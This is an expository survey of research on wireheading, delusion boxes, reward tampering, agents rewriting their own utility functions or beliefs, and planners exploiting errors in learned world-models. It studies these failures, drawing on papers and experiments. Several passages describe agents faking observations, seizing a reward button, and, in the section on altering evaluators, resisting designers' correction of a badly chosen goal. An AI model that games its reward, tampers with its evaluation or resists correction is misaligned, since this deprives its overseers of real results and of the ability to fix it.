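| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, which is part of each observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | A sequence of observations that passes a fixed test, with half the value for each step of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Having ruled out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time | Not consistently |

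For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $p$ be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it can earn without using one. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least $p$ per step, because a working box can supply the maximum reward of 1. If it does not, it can expect at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if it would earn the maximum reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore certainly better once

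$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.9 on average, the threshold is about 0.91. The agent can reach that level of confidence by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent can need far less confidence to choose the box, because the box saves time. Suppose the agent would need ten steps to pass its test honestly, but only three if it used the box to feed itself the right observations. Each step of delay halves the value of passing, so the box is the better choice when the agent's confidence $p$ that it will work exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to produce a sequence that it can predict perfectly, since the real environment would sometimes surprise it.

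The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from an observation that it wrote itself, because every environment with a working box would produce the same output from the same program. To rule out more of these environments, it has to look at what the real environment sends.

This agent shows that a utility over histories need not invite self-delusion. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the agent's prior probability of the history $h$. The agent avoids the box because $\rho(h)$ depends on which actions came before each observation. The goal-seeking agent's test uses only the observations, so it gives a forged sequence the same score as a real one.

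A knowledge-seeking agent does not prefer a plate with an apricot to one without, so the exception is not a design for the apricot robot. Ring and Orseau still suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They present their results as arguments and do not claim to have proved them all. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

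### Hibbard's two steps

Bill Hibbard wrote *Model-based Utility Functions* partly in reply to Ring and Orseau. He wanted a method that would work for many goals that people might give an agent, and he proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first finds the single program $q$ that best explains its history:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that the program would produce the history, and $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The agent then searches this program for a variable that fits a description its designers supplied. It computes utility by averaging over the values the variable might have, given the history. Until the agent has learned a good model, a separate training utility makes it explore.

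He illustrates the method with an environment of three Boolean variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new value of $s$ is true if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, and false otherwise, but with probability 0.01 this result is flipped.

The agent has two readings, which normally show $s$ and $v$. It also has a switch that replaces both with values the agent chooses, so the switch is a small delusion box. The agent's designers want it to output a guess that matches $r$, "the environment variable that is not observed".

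The agent has to discover that this variable exists. With the switch off, its two readings usually go through a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they cannot represent seven positions. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes at the position it would have reached if the switch had stayed off. The position must therefore be stored in something other than the readings. Hibbard argues that the shortest model that fits has three environment variables separate from the two readings, and that $r$ is the one that matches the designers' description.

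The agent then has no reason to use the switch, because its utility depends on $r$ and the switch does not change $r$. With accurate readings it always knows $r$, which is the value of $s$ it saw one step earlier. If it overwrites its readings for one step, its next guess of $r$ has a 1% chance of being wrong. After 100 such steps in a row it would be right only about 66% of the time, and in the long run only half the time.

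In a second example, the agent must predict a variable $s$ that it can observe. The environment picks a new random value for $s$ every four steps, and the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. With accurate readings, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. With false readings, the average falls to 0.5. If the designers had asked it to predict the reading itself, it could have set the reading to match its guess and scored 1 every time. The two goals would look the same in any record made with the switch off.

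Hibbard acknowledges that the method requires designers to know enough about the environment to write a description that fits exactly one variable in a model they have not seen. He does not specify the algorithms that would match the description to the variable. There is also no known algorithm for finding the best program, and a run of coincidences could lead the agent to a wrong one. He presents the two examples as demonstrations and does not prove that a broad class of agents would behave the same way.

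In both examples the agent can guess the variable it cares about but cannot change it. It refuses the switch because accurate readings help it guess. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate learned model would not need to keep observing. Such an agent would not gain by deceiving itself, but it might not lose anything either. Many goals like the apricot one would give a robot a reason to keep observing, since apricots can roll off plates, but that reason depends on the task.

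The formula also leaves open which model the agent should use to score an imagined future. Read literally, it makes the utility of a future history $h$ depend on $\lambda(h)$, the model the agent would hold after that history. This makes no difference in the examples, because the agent keeps the same model after training. But Hibbard expects real agents to keep learning, and a plan might then score well because it would lead the agent to adopt a model in which the designers' description fits something easier to achieve.

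### Using the present evaluator

The remedy is for the agent to evaluate predicted futures with its current utility function, like the program that applied the routine CalculateUtility to predicted results. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, calls such a design an observation-utility agent. If the utility calculation sits in a separate module, the agent has no reason to rewrite the module to output the maximum, because it evaluates predicted futures with the module's current version. A reinforcement-learning agent that plans for a high output does have a reason to rewrite it, because doing so would raise the output.

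An "observation-utility" is a utility that the agent applies to its predicted sequence of observations and actions. Despite the name, it may or may not be observation-based in the sense used here. If the utility module scores camera images, the agent will protect the module but still hold the photograph up to the camera.

Using the present evaluator keeps the agent from corrupting its goal, but it does not make the goal about the world. The designers still have to write the right function, which is hard for an aim such as making people happy. It is even harder if they cannot interpret how the agent represents the state internally, as with a neural network.

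### Learning the utility function from rewards

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) tries to let an agent learn its utility function without giving it a reason to falsify the evidence it learns from. A human principal has a true utility function that the agent does not know. The principal sees the state $s$, which includes the condition of the agent's reward sensor, and sends a reward equal to the state's true utility. The agent treats the reward it receives as evidence of what the principal wants, but this reward may differ from the one the principal sent if the agent has altered its sensor.

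The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the principal's true utility function. The agent can use $C(u)$ to compute $C(r \mid s)$, the probability that state $s$ is truly worth $r$. Everitt and Hutter assume that $B(r \mid s)$ and $C(r \mid s)$ are equal whenever the sensor is intact.

An obvious design would choose the action with the highest expected utility as the agent will judge it after it has received the reward:

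$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

This is ordinary reward maximisation. When the agent receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every utility function that does not give $s$ the value $r$, so it always concludes that a state is worth exactly the reward it received there.

Everitt and Hutter show the result with a chess player that can reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two utility functions:

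| Candidate utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function gives a loss the value 1, so the agent will then be certain that losing is good. It expects a utility of 1 from this plan and 0 from the neutral position, so it chooses to lose. Its utility concerns the board and it has no false beliefs about the board, but it has arranged to receive misleading evidence about which results the principal wants.

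They solve this by restricting the agent to actions that preserve consistency, meaning that $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward $r$ in every state $s$ to which the action might lead. Losing with the altered sensor is ruled out, because the agent is certain to receive 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to a loss being worth 1. Losing with an intact sensor is allowed, but its expected utility is $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

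Everitt and Hutter prove that for any action that passes, the value reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u} B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent now judges states by its present beliefs about the principal's utility. It can still learn, because the restriction only prevents an action from shifting those beliefs on average. The paper compares this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not make you think milk is more likely to be there, but what you see should change your mind.

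They also considered scoring every plan by the agent's present beliefs about utility, without the restriction. Over several steps, this would give the agent a reason to stop learning, because learning would change those beliefs and lead it to pursue a somewhat different aim, which would usually be worse by its present beliefs.

The results of a small simulation matched the theory. Each of its 20 states combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor, which was intact, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward or stuck at the highest. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, only states with an intact sensor passed the test for the restricted agent. The simulation shows that the method can be carried out, but the programmers supplied the possible utility functions and two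 states in which they knew the sensor was intact.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It requires that at least one action pass the test. The argument that the agent will learn the true utility also assumes the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately alters it.

A more serious limit is that the agent may consider utility functions that favour tampering. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a function that takes the whole state, including the condition of the sensor, and returns the reward the sensor would report. This is formally a utility function on states, but it is highest whenever the sensor is stuck at the maximum. No reward the agent receives can be evidence against this function, because the function always matches what the sensor reports. The designers can exclude it by allowing only functions that ignore the condition of the sensor.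 They must then be able to separate the sensor from the rest of the state, and this restriction itself makes the agent's goal about the world rather than its observations.

### Desires attached to learned concepts

In the designs discussed so far, the designers decide what the agent plans for. Steven Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* also considers agents that learn their aims from rewards. Their programs have three parts: a learned world-model, a learned estimate of how good each situation is, and a planner that uses both. The planner cannot query the true reward function about imagined situations, so it relies on the learned estimate, which a training rule corrects when rewards arrive.

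Byrnes compares this system to a planner with desires and a demon that edits them. When the reward for a situation is higher or lower than the planner's desire for it, the demon adjusts the desire using simple rules, such as giving credit to whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. The planner and the demon together maximise reward, but the planner alone pursues whichever concepts in its world-model its desires are currently attached to.

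"My reward signal" can be one of those concepts, if the agent knows enough about itself. Byrnes gives reasons why it would usually be at most one among many. The learning process may give most credit to things that come slightly before the reward, such as the sight of food, rather than to the signal itself. It also stops changing the agent's desires once they predict the rewards well. For example, a child learns that eating candy is good before learning that candy causes certain signals in the brain. By then the idea of candy already predicts the reward, so nothing makes the child want the signals themselves. Credit may also go more readily to simple sensory patterns than to abstract ideas.

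He therefore separates a weak drive to wirehead, in which an agent wants more reward all else being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants only reward. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive. He thinks a robot controlled with a reward button might or might not want to seize the button, but he still would not advise anyone to control a robot that way.

This undermines the inference from "training maximised reward" to "the agent plans to maximise reward", at least for this kind of system. The argument is informal, relies on a disputed account of the brain, and gives no probability for either outcome. It also assumes that the demon's work is incomplete. If training corrected the planner's desires until they matched the reward in every situation, including ones where the agent had seized the button, the planner would want to seize it. Whether ordinary training attaches the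 desire to the apricot or to one of its signs is a separate problem.

### When the agent can alter its own evaluator

The designs above put the evaluator out of reach of the agent's actions, but an embedded agent's model, memory and utility code are in the same physical world as the apricot. Ring and Orseau also looked at agents whose code the environment can read and change. In one special case they describe, a reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to fake its reward while still receiving true information about its surroundings. The agent earns the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so its best plan is that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. It has no reason to do its task, but it still needs information about the world to protect its code. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because the box replaces the observations that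 would warn them of danger.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, list six parts with which an embedded agent might tamper:

- the reward signal
- the function that computes the reward
- the observations
- the process that produces the observations
- the agent's stored belief about the world
- the routine that updates this belief

A cleaning robot that loses reward when it sees dirt can improve its score by closing its eyes. Under Hibbard's proposal, the robot's reward would depend on what it believes about the room. Closing its eyes would then not help, since it would have no reason to conclude that the dirt had gone. But it might find where its memory stores that belief and write "clean" there, or replace the routine that forms beliefs from observations so that every observation counts as evidence of a clean room.

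They tested the first four kinds of tampering in simulated grids, where an agent could step on a special tile that changed its rewards or observations. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently stepped on it. In one version the tile raised the reward to roughly $10^{16}$, so the result is hardly surprising. They did not test tampering with beliefs, and they say it is unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability would have an incentive to tamper with them.

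An agent built to clean a room may have a reason to falsify its own beliefs, depending on how it plans. If it tries to raise the reward that its future beliefs will produce, it has a reason to write "clean" into memory. If it instead uses its present model to judge the predicted state of the room, it has no such reason, because changing its memory would not make the room cleaner.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such reasoning protects an agent's goal. In one of their examples, a chess program that plays through a text interface discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They conclude that the power to make such changes is harmless if and only if the agent judges the future by its current utility function and anticipates how the change would alter its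 later behaviour.

The apricot robot shows why both conditions matter. Suppose it puts an apricot on the plate nine days out of ten, and can rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scores 1. If it made that change, it would have no reason to fetch apricots, and we can assume it would stop.

| How the robot values future days | Daily score if it keeps its utility function | Daily score if it rewrites it | What it does |
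|---|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 0.9 | 1 | Rewrites it |
| By its present function, expecting to act as before | 0.9 | 0.9 | Either |
| By its present function, expecting to stop fetching apricots | 0.9 | 0 | Keeps it |

Hibbard had already proved a result of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent never changes how it chooses actions, provided that it makes changes only for a strict improvement and the environment cannot read or alter its program. Everitt and colleagues drop the first condition and show that every optimal agent of the third kind in the table avoids changes that would affect its behaviour in the situations it actually reaches. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal way of acting avoids such changes.

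Both results assume that part of the agent is protected. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can rewrite its utility function or its rule for choosing actions, but not its beliefs. They also assume that the agent's changes to itself don't affect what it will perceive, which they call reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. Excluding beliefs is a large exception for Hibbard's kind of agent, because it computes utility from its world-model. If it alters that model, it changes how it will score the plate, even if it leaves the utility function alone. The reasoning that protects the utility function should also protect the model, as long as the agent can represent its own memory as part of the world and predict the effects of editing it, but the theorems don't prove this.

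The theorems also cover only what the agent has reason to do. They don't rule out a fault in its memory, a mistake in its predictions or another agent rewriting its code. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove the protected part. They first let the agent share its storage with the environment, and then have the environment carry out all the agent's computations. The present evaluator is then whatever the physical processes compute at the time, and this mechanism can fail while the agent is using it.

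An agent that guards its evaluator may also resist correction. Byrnes expects that, by default, a planner would try to sabotage the demon that edits its desires, because edited desires would make it pursue something else. The stability that prevents the apricot robot from wireheading would then also stop its designers from replacing a badly chosen goal.

### The princess in the video game

All these designs assume that the agent's hypotheses include one that is close enough to the truth. An example from an online discussion of how to give AIXI a utility function illustrates why this assumption matters. One participant imagined designers who assign high utility to sequences of actions and observations in which the agent rescues a princess. The designers mean a hero rescuing a real princess, but the agent discovers that it can produce the same sequences by playing the video game *Super Mario*.

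One proposed solution is to give the agent a separate utility function for each possible environment. The designers could then assign a high value to rescuing a princess in environments where she is real and a low value in those where she is part of a game. A utility function can refer to events the agent never observes if the hypothesis is a program that simulates the environment, because such a program has internal states that can represent those events. With a hypothesis that only gives probabilities for observations, the utility function can refer only to what the agent would see.

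The discussion included a short proof that an agent with well-specified utilities of this kind would not build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which a box is possible and assigned low utility to using one there. It shows that such utilities exist but does not make them easier to write.

Another participant objected that the true environment might not be among the hypotheses at all. Demski and Garrabrant say AIXI has a distribution over all computable environments, and the proof that it does reasonably well applies to those environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI lies outside that set. A real agent has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it is part of a world too large for it to model completely. It will settle on approximations that predict its observations well, but to compute utility correctly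 it also needs them to be accurate about the princess, and they may not be.

Suppose the apricot robot can consider only models in which an image of an apricot comes from an apricot on the plate. When it holds up the photograph and the image appears, the best available model implies that holding up photographs puts apricots on plates. If the image disappears when the robot takes the photograph away, the model can include a rule that such apricots vanish. The robot computes its utility from a variable meant to represent the apricot, uses its present evaluator and is not trying to deceive itself. It still chooses the photograph over the fruit because none of its models includes a photograph in front of a lens.

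## When planning exploits the model's errors

A robot whose models leave out photographs has the goal its designers intended, but it may still end up with an empty plate, as if its goal had been the image.

The difference between a goal about the world and a goal about observations might stop mattering once an agent plans well. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the agent's model predicts its results incorrectly. A longer search gives the agent more chances to find plans of the second kind. Researchers call choosing such plans model exploitation.

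### Three robots with an empty plate

Suppose three robots each have an empty plate and a photograph of an apricot in front of the camera. A visitor hung up the first robot's photograph while it was charging. The second robot hung up its own because it wanted the image. The third compared thousands of plans and chose to hang up the photograph because its model wrongly predicted that this would put an apricot on the plate. Each robot then learns that its plate is empty.

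| Robot | On learning that the plate is empty | The next time it plans |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived by a visitor | Fetches an apricot | Watches out for visitors |
| Wanted the image | Leaves the photograph where it is | Uses a photograph again |
| Planned with a wrong model | Fetches an apricot | Rejects the photograph, but may choose another plan that its model overrates |

The robots also differ before they learn anything. If someone offers a second camera that looks at the plate from behind, the robot that wants the image has no use for it. The other two have a reason to accept, provided they think they might be wrong.

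The deceived robot and the robot with the wrong model have the same goal, but their errors have different sources. The visitor's trick did not depend on how the deceived robot plans. The other robot's search exploited an error in its model, and after engineers correct that error, the next search may exploit another. That robot can also learn the truth only if its model can represent the truth. Otherwise, engineers have to give it more models before evidence can help.

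### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54. If a robot compares a million plans that are all worth 0, with the same kind of error, it estimates the best-looking one at about 4.9.

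The proof is short. Let $v_i$ be the true worth of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than $i'$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last expression is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, so it averages 0. The expected disappointment on the left is therefore at least 0.

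Disappointment does not always mean a bad choice. The robot with a million worthless plans loses nothing by picking the one it overrates most. When options differ in worth, choosing the highest estimate usually helps. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before, doing so picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) give the average disappointment in this case as 0.54, correcting the original paper's figure of 0.22.

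Choices get worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are wrong by up to about 20 coins in either direction. In the commenter's sample, these nine labels ranged from 36 to 60, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label got 45 coins and missed the better box.

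Plans can differ in the same way. If the apricot robot has picked up fruit thousands of times but has rarely moved anything near its lens, its predictions about the lens may be far too high or far too low. A search for the highest prediction will find the ones that are far too high.

The frequency of very large errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies systems trained on a reward learned from human feedback, with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. If very large errors in the reward are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. If they are more common, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original model.

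### The reply from a correct prior

The standard reply is that an agent should treat its estimates as noisy and discount them. Suppose the true worth of plans is normally distributed around 0 with variance $\tau^2$, and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, a plan with estimate $\tilde v_i$ is worth on average

$$\mathbb{E}[v_i \mid \tilde v_i] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\tilde v_i.$$

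If all million plans are worth 0 and the robot knows this, then $\tau = 0$ and it discounts the estimate of 4.9 to 0. If instead $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, the highest of a million estimates is about 6.9. The robot halves it to about 3.4, which is what the plan is worth on average.

With the right prior, the robot expects no disappointment however many plans it compares. The discounted value is already the plan's average worth given its estimate. The robot learns nothing more from knowing that this estimate was the highest, because it worked that out from the same estimates. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that discounting only produces new estimates with the same problem, which is true if the prior is wrong.

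To see how much harm a wrong prior can do, suppose that 1,000 of the million plans involve moving things near the lens. The robot's errors in estimating the worth of these plans have a standard deviation of 10, but it believes the standard deviation is 1 for all plans. True worth has the same distribution in both groups, with $\tau = 1$.

| | Best-looking ordinary plan | Best-looking plan near the lens |
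|---|---|---|
| Estimate before discounting | 6.9 | 33 |
| Value after the robot halves it | 3.4 | 16 |
| True worth, on average | 3.4 | 0.3 |

The robot chooses a plan worth 0.3 over an ordinary plan worth 3.4. If it knew how large its errors near the lens were, it would divide 33 by 101, get 0.3 and choose the ordinary plan.

The worry about strong planners therefore depends on the agent having a wrong prior or making errors it cannot represent. Both are likely in practice. The Bayesian method requires probability distributions, and Ben-Haim asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning solves this form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target when someone optimises for it. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

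The *AISC team report*, on agents that limit how hard they optimise, explains why the right prior is hard to get. The best actions usually lie outside the cases where designers have plenty of data, so the agent has to rely on its prior beliefs about how reliable its estimates are. It may also lack the computing power to work out how much to discount those estimates. The report accepts that an agent with ideal beliefs would do best to maximise expected value, though its choice might still turn out badly.

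### How accurate a model has to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a model can be inaccurate without misleading a planner. It calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. The main theorem is that if the policies under comparison can vary continuously, a model that differs from the real environment is exploitable unless the two rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

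A policy sets the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. If a small change to these probabilities improves the policy in reality but worsens it according to the model, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. The proof shows that such a change exists unless one of the exceptions applies, even if we consider only nearly optimal policies.

But the theorem doesn't say that a planner will choose a bad policy, or that the reversal matters. The paper therefore also asks when a model can reverse two policies by more than some amount $\varepsilon$, meaning that reality favours one by more than $\varepsilon$ while the model favours the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the most by which the model can be wrong about the probability of any event at the next step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No such reversal is possible if the effective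 planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps if the model is wrong by at most 1 percentage point, and 101 steps if the model is a hundred times more accurate. The guarantee therefore covers a long plan only if the model is very accurate. The results apply only to environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, so they do not cover the apricot robot directly.

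### A planner that loses solutions it had found

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens when a planner searches longer with a learned model. In one task, Wall, a simulated agent must go through a door between two rooms. The planner receives a picture of the goal and uses a published world-model, DINO-WM, to predict how close a sequence of 25 actions will bring the agent to the goal. It samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 predicted to bring the agent closest, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues ran the resulting plan in the simulator after each round, on 148 problems.

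The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when the search ran for 60. Meanwhile the model's predictions kept improving. The planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. Wherever the researchers could compare a failing final plan with an earlier working one, the model rated the failing plan higher.

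The researchers traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. The agent moves two units for each unit of action in the images, but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore learned to predict half the actual change in position, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate after 30 rounds was 82%, and the planner lost only 5% of the problems it had solved.

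Longer search did not always do this much harm. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. With longer search, seven failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved before. The other six failed on at most 8%, including two that failed on none.

The model's own predictions barely helped to identify failing plans. On Wall, the predicted distance to the goal separated working plans from failing ones no better than chance. Tian and colleagues instead trained a small second network to infer the action taken between two successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% without changing the world-model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) changes the model's training instead. Its method searches for the small changes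 to states and actions that most worsen the model's predictions, and trains the model on those cases.

### Whether an agent should maximise an evaluation

Some AI safety researchers conclude that nobody should build an agent that searches for the plan with the highest evaluation. One part of such an agent searches for any plan that scores well, while another part has to avoid giving bad plans high scores. These researchers expect that if the range of possible plans is wide enough, any evaluation people know how to write will give some bad plan a high score, even for a task as simple as moving one strawberry.

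This criticism applies to two different designs. One robot aims to find a plan that its designer would rate highly, so it achieves its aim even if the plan would get the highest rating only because its description is confusing. The other aims to get an apricot on the plate and ranks every possible plan by its predicted success, so it fails if it picks a plan that its model overrates. Only the first robot prefers a good evaluation to a good result, but both search for the highest score and so are exposed to errors in the evaluation.

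The critics propose instead an agent that thinks of a few plans likely to get what it wants, compares them and picks one. It can also plan its own thinking. For example, a robot that wants an apricot on the plate and knows that its predictions fail in strange cases has a reason not to search for them.

One reply is that any agent preferring better-looking plans selects for errors to some degree, even if it only improves a single plan step by step. Another is that an agent that searches less may lose to a competitor that searches more. The critics answer that the competitor would waste much of its effort finding plans that fool it and defending itself against them. A third reply is that maximising can be perfectly safe, as when the evaluation gives 1 to one exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else. The critics accept this, but point out that it works only when the designers could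 have written out the plan themselves.

A compromise is for the agent to choose at random among plans that score above some threshold. This makes it less likely to choose a plan that exploits an extreme error in the model, but bad plans may pass the threshold too, and the designers have to decide which plans the agent draws from.

The Wall experiment gives some support to both sides. Stopping the search at its best round raised the success rate from 39% to 56%, but the full search reached 76% with the consistency penalty and 82% with the corrected model. On this task, fixing the evaluation worked better than limiting the search. However, a sequence of 25 movements in two rooms offers few ways to exploit errors in an evaluation, compared with plans that involve persuading people or writing software.

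### A failed goal or a different goal

An observer may not be able to tell from an agent's choices at one time whether it has a wrong model or a different goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some other reward function would produce the same reversal with a correct model. Someone who saw the robot choose the photograph over fetching an apricot could therefore explain the choice by a wrong model or by a different goal.

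Correcting the model separates the two explanations. On Wall, the researchers corrected the model without changing the planner's goal, and the success rate more than doubled. If a robot wants the image, a better model will only make it better at producing that image, for example with a photograph. A better model would also not help a robot that had learned the wrong goal in training, which is a separate problem. Hibbard's argument that model-based utilities prevent self-delusion is about what an agent has reason to want, so it does not rule out errors of this kind.

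Model exploitation also harms agents with observation-based goals. The planner in the Wall experiment was trying to match a picture, but after round 11 its plans typically ended further from that picture by its own measure. It reached neither the right position nor the right image, so exploiting a model's errors does not in general turn a goal about the world into a goal about observations.

A better argument for collapse assumes that the agent keeps learning. The robot can correct its model when a plan fails to produce the image it predicted, but it notices nothing wrong when a plan produces the image without an apricot. Over time, experience may remove the errors that lead to the wrong image and leave those that lead to the right image and an empty plate. The robot would then increasingly act as if it wanted the image.

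This is a serious practical problem, but the robot's goal is still to have an apricot on the plate. It would still have a reason to use a second camera, ask someone to look at the plate, or test whether the apricot can be picked up. Each check reveals some hidden errors, and a robot that wants only the image has no reason to run any of these checks. If no check is possible, the two robots may behave identically, and the one that wants an apricot on the plate will fail without finding out.

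## Whether training can make an agent pursue the cause and not the signal

Designers wrote the goals of the robots with the empty plates. A robot that instead learns its goal from examples or rewards receives all its training data as signals. The hypothesis that its goal is the signal therefore fits the data at least as well as the hypothesis that its goal is the signal's cause. This is the basis of the claim that training cannot select one goal over the other.

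### The strawberry and the scarf

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a hypothetical project to teach an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person places objects on the pedestal. An observer presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there, and each press labels the scene as a positive example. After training, the AI can put its own objects in the room.

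Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, someone carries it to the pedestal, and the observer sees it, judges that it is a strawberry and presses the button. The people mean the strawberry on the pedestal, but they can only indicate it through the observer's judgement and her press of the button. The examples fit several concepts about equally well, such as "objects from strawberry farms", "objects that the observer takes for strawberries" and "anything that gets the button pressed". An AI that learned the last of these might make a small robot that runs to the button and presses it.

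Concepts from later in the chain can even fit the examples better. Suppose the observer slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. This example is positive because the button was pressed, which no fact about strawberries explains. A concept about the button covers such accidents as well as the usual cases where a strawberry leads to a press. Arbital concludes that for an AI that understands the whole chain, the best predictor of the labels will always be whatever presses the button. An AI may understand strawberries long before it understands people, so the problem might not appear until the AI is very capable.

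### What ten wrong labels cost

Suppose the observer labels 1,000 scenes and gets 10 wrong. In six of them she mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, and in four, including the one with the scarf, she hits the button by accident. We can compare hypotheses by the probability they give to the labels, measured in bits, where each bit of cost halves the probability. The hypothesis "the button went down" predicts every label with certainty, so it costs nothing. The hypothesis "there was a strawberry" has to allow for errors, and with an error rate of 1% it costs

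$$10\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}+990\log_2\frac{1}{0.99}\approx 66.4+14.4=80.8 \text{ bits}.$$

| What makes a scene positive | Wrong labels out of 1,000 | Cost for 1,000 labels | Cost for 10,000 labels at the same error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 10 | 81 bits | 808 bits |
| The observer thinks there is one | 4 | 38 bits | 376 bits |
| The button goes down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

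The usual reply is that learners also favour simple hypotheses. If each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability, "there was a strawberry" is more probable than its rival as long as its description is more than 81 bits shorter. Eighty-one bits is only about ten characters of ordinary text, and describing how a person sees, judges and moves her hand would surely take much more. If the strawberry hypothesis were 10,000 bits shorter, it would remain more probable until the AI had seen about 124,000 labels.

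This reply works for an AI that would have to describe the observer from scratch. An AI with a good world-model already has variables for the observer and the button, because it needs them to predict what happens in the room, so it only has to specify which variable the label matches. In a model with a million variables, specifying any one of them takes about 20 bits, so the strawberry is almost no simpler to specify than the button.

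But the 81 bits also depend on how the AI learns, because they are a penalty for treating each wrong label as random noise in the concept itself. The AI could instead assume that the goal is a strawberry on the pedestal and that the labels come from a person who sometimes mistakes plastic for fruit and sometimes slips. This predicts the labels as well as the button hypothesis does. Unfortunately, so does the hypothesis that the goal is for the observer to think she sees a strawberry, with the same account of her slips. Once the AI models the whole chain from the pedestal to the label, it explains the labels the same way whichever link is the goal.

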